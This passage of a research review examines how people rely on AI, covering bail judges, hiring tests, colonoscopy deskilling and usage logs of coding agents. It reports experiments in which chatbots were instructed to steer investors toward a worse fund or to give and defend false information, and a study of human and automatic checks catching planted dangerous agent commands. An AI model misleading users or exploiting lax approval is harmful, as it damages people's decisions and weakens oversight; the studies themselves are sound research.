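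This experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because participants also received feedback, which taught them that the chatbot was often wrong. People at work may not discover that for months. Payment and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles done without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent, so some participants may have rejected wrong answers because they had become better at the puzzles. Researchers could separate the effects by comparing four groups that received payment, feedback, both or neither.

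Payment can also distort the measure of reliance, as the bonuses for independent work did in the photograph experiment by Holstein and colleagues. On photographs where the AI was better than people, the bonus offered only when the AI was less confident reduced acceptance of its labels from 73 to 52 percent. Participants' accuracy rose from 81 to 87 percent, though it should have fallen if they had actually relied on the AI less. Many of them had probably used the AI's label without pressing the button to accept it. One participant explained that when the AI confirmed a guess they were fairly sure of, "then I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

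Without any bonus, participants chose to solve a photograph themselves and then gave the AI's answer 17 percent of the time. This rose to 32 percent with the limited bonus and 45 percent when every photograph carried one. Some of these matches were honest, because a person who studies the photograph may reach the same answer as the AI. Researchers who want to measure reliance should therefore pay for correct final answers, not for any particular way of reaching them.

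### No chance to check

If an experiment gave Ines and Paul a contract summary but not the contract, both would have to judge the summary by how plausible it sounded, and they might get the same score. Paul is less likely than Ines to pass on a mistake because he checks the summary against the contract, which he couldn't do in this experiment.

Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. This rule makes sense for puzzles that people can solve in their heads, but the results may not apply to questions that people would normally look up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had searched for the right one elsewhere, so some of the improvement in their paid groups may have come from web searches and not from better judgement of the AI.

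A better experiment would include the source documents, make each check require a little time or money, and record who checks what. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and opening the source, which always reveals the truth, costs 2 cents. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, each check is worth 5 cents on average and people should make it. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, a check is worth only 1 cent and they should skip it. Researchers could tell participants the error rate and compare the two conditions to find out whether people check when it is worth the cost, which they cannot learn from an acceptance rate.

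### Why chatbots do not fit the accept-or-reject format

Experiments on reliance were first designed for systems that give a single label, such as "will repay" or "will default". The few recent studies of reliance on language models have mostly kept this format by asking whether a factual statement is true. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the format doesn't work for ordinary conversations with a chatbot, partly because these often have no clear first answer or single moment of decision.

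A chatbot's answer can also be partly right. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may keep its structure, rewrite its opening and delete an invented qualification. Recording this as either "accepted" or "rejected" would leave out which parts the person kept, changed and deleted. Other requests, such as advice about whether to leave a partner, have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't classify the advice as right or wrong.

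Measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version does not show whether people kept the right parts. Suppose researchers plant an error in one sentence of a summary that has twenty sentences of equal length. A user who deletes only the sentence with the error and a user who deletes only a correct sentence both keep 95 percent of the text. Researchers also need to check whether the error remains.

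For requests without a right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, if necessary days or weeks later. People who followed the chatbot and failed to achieve their goal would count as having overrelied. But outcomes depend partly on luck, a problem Fok and Weld identified. Outcomes are more useful for comparing large groups, such as people randomly assigned to have a chatbot or not, because good and bad luck should be about equally common in both.

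### A fund that was worse whatever the market did

Researchers can let people chat freely and still end the experiment with a choice that has a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* with 3,700 participants, whose earnings depended on what they or their partners chose. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 percent.

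| Invested each period | Left after fees in fund A | Left after fees in fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 | (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

Any rise or fall in the index multiplies both amounts equally, so it doesn't change which fund is better. Fund A is the right choice for anyone who invests 66 units or less, and fund B is right for everyone else. The researchers therefore didn't need to know each investor's risk tolerance, and the investors had enough information to find the right answer.

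Some investors chose alone. Others exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one randomly chosen fund. The study presented the chatbot to some of these investors as their bank's, and they knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Another group chatted with a human participant who earned a commission for selling one of the funds.

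| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The chatbot could therefore help or harm people, depending on its instructions. It was also more persuasive than the human advisers in both directions. In a smaller group, people who said they worked as financial advisers narrowed but did not close the gap. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund in 99 percent of 1,000 test cases, so it was able to do the task.

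Telling investors about the bank's financial interest made no measurable difference. They knew the bank might profit from their choice but didn't know which fund would earn it the bonus, so they had little reason to reject one recommendation over another. A warning that named the fund might have worked better.

This design avoids several of the flaws described above. Investors did not have to give an answer before seeing advice, because a group without advice provided the comparison. They could question the chatbot in their own words and check its claims with some arithmetic. The chatbot promoted each fund at random, so Greubel and colleagues could measure the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

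The experiment's weakness is that investors had little to lose. Choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 50 units each period about 3 pence on average, and no one's expected loss reached 9 pence. The bank or the human adviser stood to gain £2.50. Following the chatbot to save a minute of arithmetic may have been reasonable. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly a chatbot can steer people than of how many would let it choose a fund for their pension. A bigger difference in fees would make mistakes more expensive, but it could also make the better fund easier to spot.

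### Expert players and AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 expert players who wanted to win. In 24 question-answering matches, the players worked with 16 AI agents and could choose when and how to use them. The researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to delegate a question without seeing the AI's answer, and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer the player had seen. Most experiments cover only one of these forms of reliance, so they can't show whether people who delegate too readily also accept bad suggestions.

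The teams of people and AI did better than either alone. Players underrelied on correct suggestions in 3.7 percent of opportunities and overrelied on misleading ones in 1.5 percent. The difference between that 1.5 percent and the 79.8 percent in Shaw and Nave's first experiment doesn't show that experts are fifty times more careful. Shaw and Nave counted only wrong answers that people had requested, while the rates in the matches, if they are shares of all adoption decisions, also depend on how often the agents were wrong.

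The players' own first answers still misled them. Underreliance rose to 60.7 percent when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's initial wrong answer. The player may have had a correct suggestion from another agent but preferred the one that confirmed that answer. An experiment with a single adviser could not reveal this mistake, because when the only advice agrees with a wrong answer, the player has no correct advice to reject.

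When players disagreed with real AI agents, the agents' reported confidence was hardly better than chance at indicating whether the agents were right. Studies with a simulated AI may hide this problem, because researchers often give the AI confidence figures that match its accuracy. Participants may then look better at using AI than they would be with a real product.

Twenty-three players is a small sample, even if each makes many decisions, and skilled quiz players may be unusually good at judging what they know. Trivia questions also have answers that everyone accepts on hearing them. To find out whether these results apply to doctors or loan officers, Gor and colleagues would need medical or lending cases whose right answers are known but not obvious.

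## What do real decisions reveal about reliance on AI at work?

Unlike most laboratory studies, workplace records cover experienced people making decisions that matter, such as whom to jail before trial, whom to hire and whether a patient has a growth that could become cancer. But the records rarely show what the person would have decided without the AI, and they often don't show the right answer either. The study of Danish doctors linked survey responses to national records, while the research in this section starts from the decisions. Much of it comes from economists who have found ways to estimate what the records leave out.

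### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that the responsible person rejects. Employers can calculate it from their own records, but it does not show whether staff rely on the AI too much or too little.

Suppose claims handlers at an insurance company reject 20 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2 percent.

| Wrong recommendations | Fewest errors that get through | Most errors that get through | Fewest right recommendations rejected |
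|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If handlers override 20 of an AI's recommendations and the AI is wrong 100 times, at least 80 errors get through. If it is wrong 10 times, the handlers may have caught every error, but they must also have rejected at least 10 correct recommendations. A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, because the overrides themselves may be mistakes. An employer with a legal duty to keep a person in charge may still present frequent overrides as proof of vigilance.

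Accepted recommendations are also ambiguous evidence of reliance, as with the experienced loan officer who already agreed with the AI. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive measures. A judge who has already decided to be strict can cite a high score and ignore a low one. When she cites a high score, her file shows agreement with the algorithm even though it had no effect on her decision.

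### Did the recommendation change the decision?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges decide whether defendants go free or stay in jail until their trial. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it recommends detention for anyone who scores 6. The judges rejected 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, 12 percent of its recommendations to release, and 18 percent overall.

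Defendants just below the cutoff for a score of 6 are much like those just above it, but the share judges released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff. The algorithm therefore seems to have changed about 14 in every 100 decisions near that point. Judges detained a much larger share, 46 percent, of all the defendants it recommended detaining. They would probably have jailed many of these defendants without the algorithm, although borderline cases may not be typical.

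Researchers can also compare cases with and without a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with judges worrying less about mistakes when they can point to an algorithm that recommended the same decision. If so, a judge may follow the algorithm without believing it predicts better than she does.

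Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) found that in felony sentencing, risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. This shows that the scores influence judges, but to find out whether judges rely on them too much or too little, researchers also need to know which decisions were right.

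### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court learns whether a defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again only if the judge released them. If the judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for cases decided a certain way. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) notes that historical data alone cannot directly show what would have happened under a different decision rule. Employers and banks have the same problem with applicants they reject.

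A judge's records may not show whether overriding an algorithm was right, because they don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, and a judge releases 880 and jails the other 120. Of the 880, 88 miss a hearing or are arrested again. If the judge had followed the algorithm and released all 1,000, between 8.8 and 20.8 percent of them would have done so. At the low end, none of the 120 would have, and every override was a mistake. At the high end, all 120 would have, and every override was right.

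Overrides in the other direction are easier to check, because the court sees the result when a judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing. An audit that uses only observed outcomes will therefore find the judge's lenient mistakes but miss her harsh ones.

Studies of bail decisions can be inconclusive because no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

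### Learning from lenient judges

Random assignment can fill much of this gap. The court that Angelova and colleagues studied ran day and night, with about 60 judges working in rotation. Among defendants whose cases came up at similar times, chance largely determined which judge each one got, so all the judges saw similar people. Researchers can therefore use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to similar people whom strict judges jailed.

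The method has four steps:

1. Compare judges who release different shares of defendants. For example, one judge releases 70 percent, of whom 11 percent commit misconduct, and another releases 85 percent, of whom 12.5 percent do.
2. Extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone. On a straight line, misconduct would be 14 percent. The strict judge's released defendants account for 7.7 of the expected 14 cases per 100 defendants. The other 6.3 would have come from the 30 people she jailed, a rate of 21 percent, so she did tend to jail riskier people.
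3. Repeat the calculation for defendants below various risk scores, to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm chose whom to release.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

The fourth step separates skill from leniency. A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends may be more cautious. If she ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, the people she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release at her level of strictness, so any difference in the rates must come from releasing different people.

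Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used random assignment in a similar way to estimate average risk by race in New York City. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences in judges' leniency to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They simulated results for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, using several assumptions about what the judges knew that was missing from the data.

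### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, but the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 41 to 97 percent.

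The judges' records contain a simpler sign of the same problem. The people released by strict judges caused no less trouble than those released by lenient judges. If strict judges were jailing the most dangerous defendants, the people they released should have caused less.

The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. Per 100 defendants, jailing 17 people prevented only about 1.5 cases of misconduct (13.2 instead of 14.7), which suggests that the jailed defendants were less risky than those released. This calculation is rough because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent estimate would change the estimated risk of the jailed group by about six points.

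The algorithm did not perform well either. If the roughly 80 percent of defendants it rated safest had been released, an estimated 13.8 percent would have committed misconduct, less than a percentage point lower than if the same number had been released at random.

These estimates depend on extending a trend beyond most of the data. To check how much this matters, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise, so luck does not explain the differences between judges well.

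The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have had other goals, such as preventing violence even if more people missed hearings, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their cost to society. One limitation is that the study measures new offences by arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

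By the law's standard, most of these judges underrelied on the algorithm. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, so always following it would have been overreliance. These better judges overrode it about as often as the rest, so a supervisor could not have identified them from their override rates. They differed mainly in which recommendations they rejected, which gave them a smaller discrimination loss. Ordering every judge to follow the algorithm would probably reduce misconduct overall but make the best judges' decisions worse.

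### What the person knows and the algorithm doesn't

People can have good reasons to override an algorithm when they have private information, meaning facts the algorithm does not use. The bail judges' files included notes on homelessness, signs of mental illness and threats to witnesses, none of which affected the risk score. Judges usually decided from these files before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

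To test whether private information helped the judges, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated their decisions using only the information available to the first algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they used something useful that the algorithm lacked. The other judges did worse than their imitations, so whatever else influenced their decisions mostly added noise.

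The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. This part of the evidence is only suggestive, because the records were too noisy to classify individual judges with confidence.

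Overriding a confident algorithm requires strong evidence. An AI might give a loan applicant a 90 percent chance of repaying, or odds of 9 to 1, before the loan officer learns that the applicant has just lost his job. If the bank refuses anyone more likely to default than repay, the officer should override the AI only if such news is more than nine times as common among similar applicants who default as among those who repay. If the AI's estimate already accounted for the job loss, the officer would be counting it twice.

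Some people who depart from standard advice probably know better. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because of their expertise. To learn which overrides have good reasons, an employer could ask staff to record their reasons before they know the outcome. It could then compare results by type of reason, if it can observe enough of the outcomes.

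### A test for mistakes that private information cannot excuse

A judge accused of prediction mistakes can always reply that she knew something the researchers didn't, or that she cares more than they do about keeping people out of jail. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives conditions under which researchers can detect systematic prediction mistakes despite these objections, and derives a statistical test for such mistakes.

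In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants who have missed court dates before and 100 who have not. She releases 60 from each group.

| | Earlier missed dates | No missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 60 |
| Released and missed court | 18 (30%) | 6 (10%) |
| Jailed | 40 | 40 |
| Would have missed court if released | Not needed | 6 (15%) |

The 15 percent estimate relies on the random assignment of defendants to judges. Lenient judges' results suggest that 12 of every 100 defendants with no missed dates would miss court if all were released. Six of those 12 were among the people she released, so about six must be among the 40 she jailed.

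If the judge's predictions were accurate, she would release people whose risk, given what she knew, was below some limit and jail those above it. The limit would depend on how much she minds jailing people, but no limit can justify her releasing one group with an average risk of 30 percent and jailing another with an average risk of 15 percent. Private information doesn't excuse her, because using it well would have helped her keep the riskier people in jail.

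The argument assumes that the judge applies the same limit on risk to both groups. If she thinks it unfair to jail people for old mistakes, she may accept a higher risk from those who have missed court before, and her decisions could then be consistent with accurate predictions. Researchers therefore have to argue that the characteristic they compare affects decisions only through risk. A judge who passes the test may still predict badly, since the data can't reveal every kind of mistake.

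If a judge fails the test even though a risk score already reflects the difference between the groups, she is giving the score too little weight in at least some cases. The remedy may be to show her where her predictions go wrong.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red from answers to an online questionnaire. Managers could see the rating but were free to hire anyone. The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

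The companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at locations that had just started using it with changes over the same period at locations that had not. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between locations and of economic changes that affect all of them. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. Some managers must have used the test's ratings, since the test would have had no effect if everyone had ignored them.

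The researchers then measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose a manager has three green applicants and two yellow ones for two jobs. If she hires one of each colour, she has passed over two greens for a yellow, so she has made two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. This adjustment matters because a manager with no green applicants cannot pass any over, however little she thinks of the test.

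The average exception rate was 22 percent. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time, even compared with other managers at the same location. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more. Converting the study's estimates into percentages gives these gains in how long workers stayed:

| Exception rate at the location | Gain from introducing the test |
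|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | about 45% |
| Average | about 26% |
| One standard deviation above average | about 9% |

This suggests that many managers underrelied on the test, but there are other possible explanations. The records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would seem to have overruled the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. Managers might also have preferred people who worked faster but left sooner. But in the six companies with data on output, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive workers.

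Perhaps the best evidence comes from applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month, because it shows how long some of the passed-over applicants stayed once hired. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, which could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds is therefore stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows. Because managers did eventually choose these applicants, they may have been better than those who were never hired.

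The study offers little evidence of overreliance. A manager who always followed the test may have missed excellent yellow applicants, but the company never saw how they would have performed. A company could find out by hiring a small random share of the people it would normally reject. A bank could do the same with small loans, but a court could hardly jail or release people at random for research.

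These managers also did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' discretion may be more valuable when hiring for skilled jobs. Both the hiring test and the bail score were much simpler than current AI systems, and neither could generate arguments for its recommendation as a chatbot can.

### Taking the AI away

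Override rates and outcomes do not show whether people could still do the work alone. To measure this kind of dependence, researchers can use a withdrawal design, in which they measure people's performance before introducing the AI, let them use it for a while, and then take it away and measure again.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics where 19 doctors examined patients' bowels with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marked possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the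 three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a form of overreliance that override rates can't measure, because doctors working without AI have no recommendations to override.

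But the periods before and after the clinics introduced the AI also differed in other ways. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI, told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed a very short time to lose a skill built up over 26 years.

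The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Detection still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The two clinics that had found the most adenomas at first also saw the largest falls, which may partly reflect unusually good luck in the earlier period.

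Detection with the AI on was lower than before the doctors had any AI, though that difference could be chance. A busier schedule or a change in patients could have reduced detection on all days, but so could a loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for. These results do not show which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the study does not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

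A control group would help separate these explanations. If detection had fallen by four points over the same months at similar clinics without AI, only two of the six points could be attributed to the AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide.

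| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But the experienced doctors had not found more growths with the AI either, so they may have paid little attention to it and not come to rely on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall in their detection rate from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors had, on average, about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which may have hidden some dependence on the AI.

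The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI again. The effect may also differ for people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors in Poland in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and found that those who had trained with AI later had better quality measures than those who had trained without it.

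*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, who call for randomised crossover trials. In such a trial, doctors would work with and without AI in a random order, so that changes in workload or patients would affect both conditions about equally. The researchers should also record which of the AI's marks each doctor acted on. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study reports this, so they cannot show whether the doctors who followed the AI most closely also did worst without it.

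## What do usage logs and public errors reveal about reliance on chatbots and agents?

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants can record whether each of their millions of users accepts, edits or ignores a suggestion, a detail missing from the colonoscopy studies. Their logs also include use that people might not admit to in a survey. But a log rarely shows whether the output was right or whether the user checked it somewhere else. With public errors, such as invented cases in court filings, the mistake is clear, but nobody knows how many people used AI and caught its mistakes in time.

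### What a provider can observe

Providers log how people use chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Most log entries can be explained in more than one way.

| What the log records | What it may mean | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts a suggested edit | She is relying on the AI | She was about to write the same thing |
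| The user lets an agent act without asking | She has stopped checking | She checks the finished work instead |
| The user interrupts the agent | She has spotted a mistake | She has changed her mind about the task |
| The user copies an answer | She will use it as it is | She will check or rewrite it elsewhere |
| The user asks a follow-up question | She doubts the answer | She wants more detail |

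Ines and Paul would leave the same log if Paul opened the contract in another program.

Providers may also collect these figures for other purposes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research on GitHub, a platform for programmers. That research found that the share of AI suggestions people accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than other measures were. But a programmer can feel productive while accepting faulty code, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of careful use.

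### When users stop approving each step

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, studied how much freedom people give its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, the agent asked users by default to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, gives these figures:

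| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Work steps in which the user interrupted the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic thinks that users approve each action at first, so they rarely need to interrupt, but as they gain experience they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are just as watchful, although that is plausible. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose a new user refuses six actions and interrupts five times per 100 steps. A year later, she approves everything automatically and interrupts nine times per 100 steps. Her interruption rate has almost doubled, but she intervenes nine times instead of eleven.

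Experienced users may also have learned to give clearer instructions, or learned which tasks the agent does well, so that they can safely check less. Or they may have become careless after many sessions without a serious failure. Anthropic would have to compare the finished work to tell these explanations apart. Careless users should let more errors through than skilled users on similar tasks. If users have switched to stepping in when needed, their interruptions should cluster where the agent was going wrong.

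A fourth possibility is that nobody changed, and people who approve everything were more likely to keep using the agent. If 20 of 100 new users approve everything from the start, and all 20 stay but only 30 of the other 80 do, the rate rises from 20 percent to 40 percent (20 of the remaining 50). The automatic approval rate passed 40 percent at around 750 sessions. The data covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Following the same people over time would show how many changed their habits.

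In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, but its logs recorded only reliance. Users may have given the agent longer tasks without feeling any differently about it.

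People also oversee agents less on complex tasks. The Decoder reports that among customers who connect to Claude through their own software, humans had some form of oversight over 87 percent of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks may involve too many actions for people to approve each one, but mistakes in them may also be harder to find afterwards.

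### What people do at the approval prompt

People may approve an agent's requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent showed them.

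Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve actions by reflex. But users may have more reason to reject plans, since even a sound plan may not be what they want, whereas most commands are routine. Like an override rate, the 97 percent figure alone doesn't show how careful people are.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic check, which reviews each action and blocks risky ones, caught 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It missed only six of the commands that testers caught, so using both would have caught 943.

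The testers worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have hurt them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

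Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. Before then, users who stopped approving actions had usually chosen to stop. Now they may only have kept the default, so researchers can't compare the two periods as if both showed people's choices.

### Overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in how people scroll, type and paste. They recruited 77 people from two universities, whose average age was 22, and recorded their activity through a browser extension that participants installed. Participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which had instructions to give false information and defend it if challenged. They had 15 minutes for each task.

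| Task | Planted errors | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | How much worse the person ranked items with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the errors left in the plan |

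The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to help group similar ones. They found 154 groups and kept the 54 that gave consistent results. Of these, 18 came from people with notably high or low scores. Five patterns stood out:

- When planning the trip, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Low scorers did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
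- Low scorers often read the task page closely at the start of the summary and trip tasks.
- When ranking items, high scorers went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, while low scorers read it once and finished alone.
- When summarising, high scorers scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks, while low scorers changed particular words.
- Some high scorers in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer. One wrote that "it convinced me".

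In the last pattern, which covered only nine people, participants doubted the chatbot and then asked the same chatbot whether it was right. Providers should therefore be cautious about counting follow-up questions as checking.

The link between pasting and overreliance partly results from how the scores are calculated. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, and a short travel plan has room for fewer errors than a long one. A ranking score of 0 also doesn't mean the chatbot had no effect, because the researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. If the chatbot changed people's error totals by between −10 and +40 points, someone it did not affect would score 0.2.

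Each person also had only one score per task, which the researchers applied to every ten-second stretch of the recording. A careful minute by a high scorer therefore counted as the behaviour of someone who overrelied. The stretches overlapped, so a 15-minute task contained almost 900 of them, yet the whole set came from just 77 people.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to predict overreliance. The study also had no accurate chatbot for comparison. If people also paste quickly from accurate chatbots, a warning triggered by fast pasting would often interrupt people who are sensibly saving time.

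### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a database of such incidents. It listed 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

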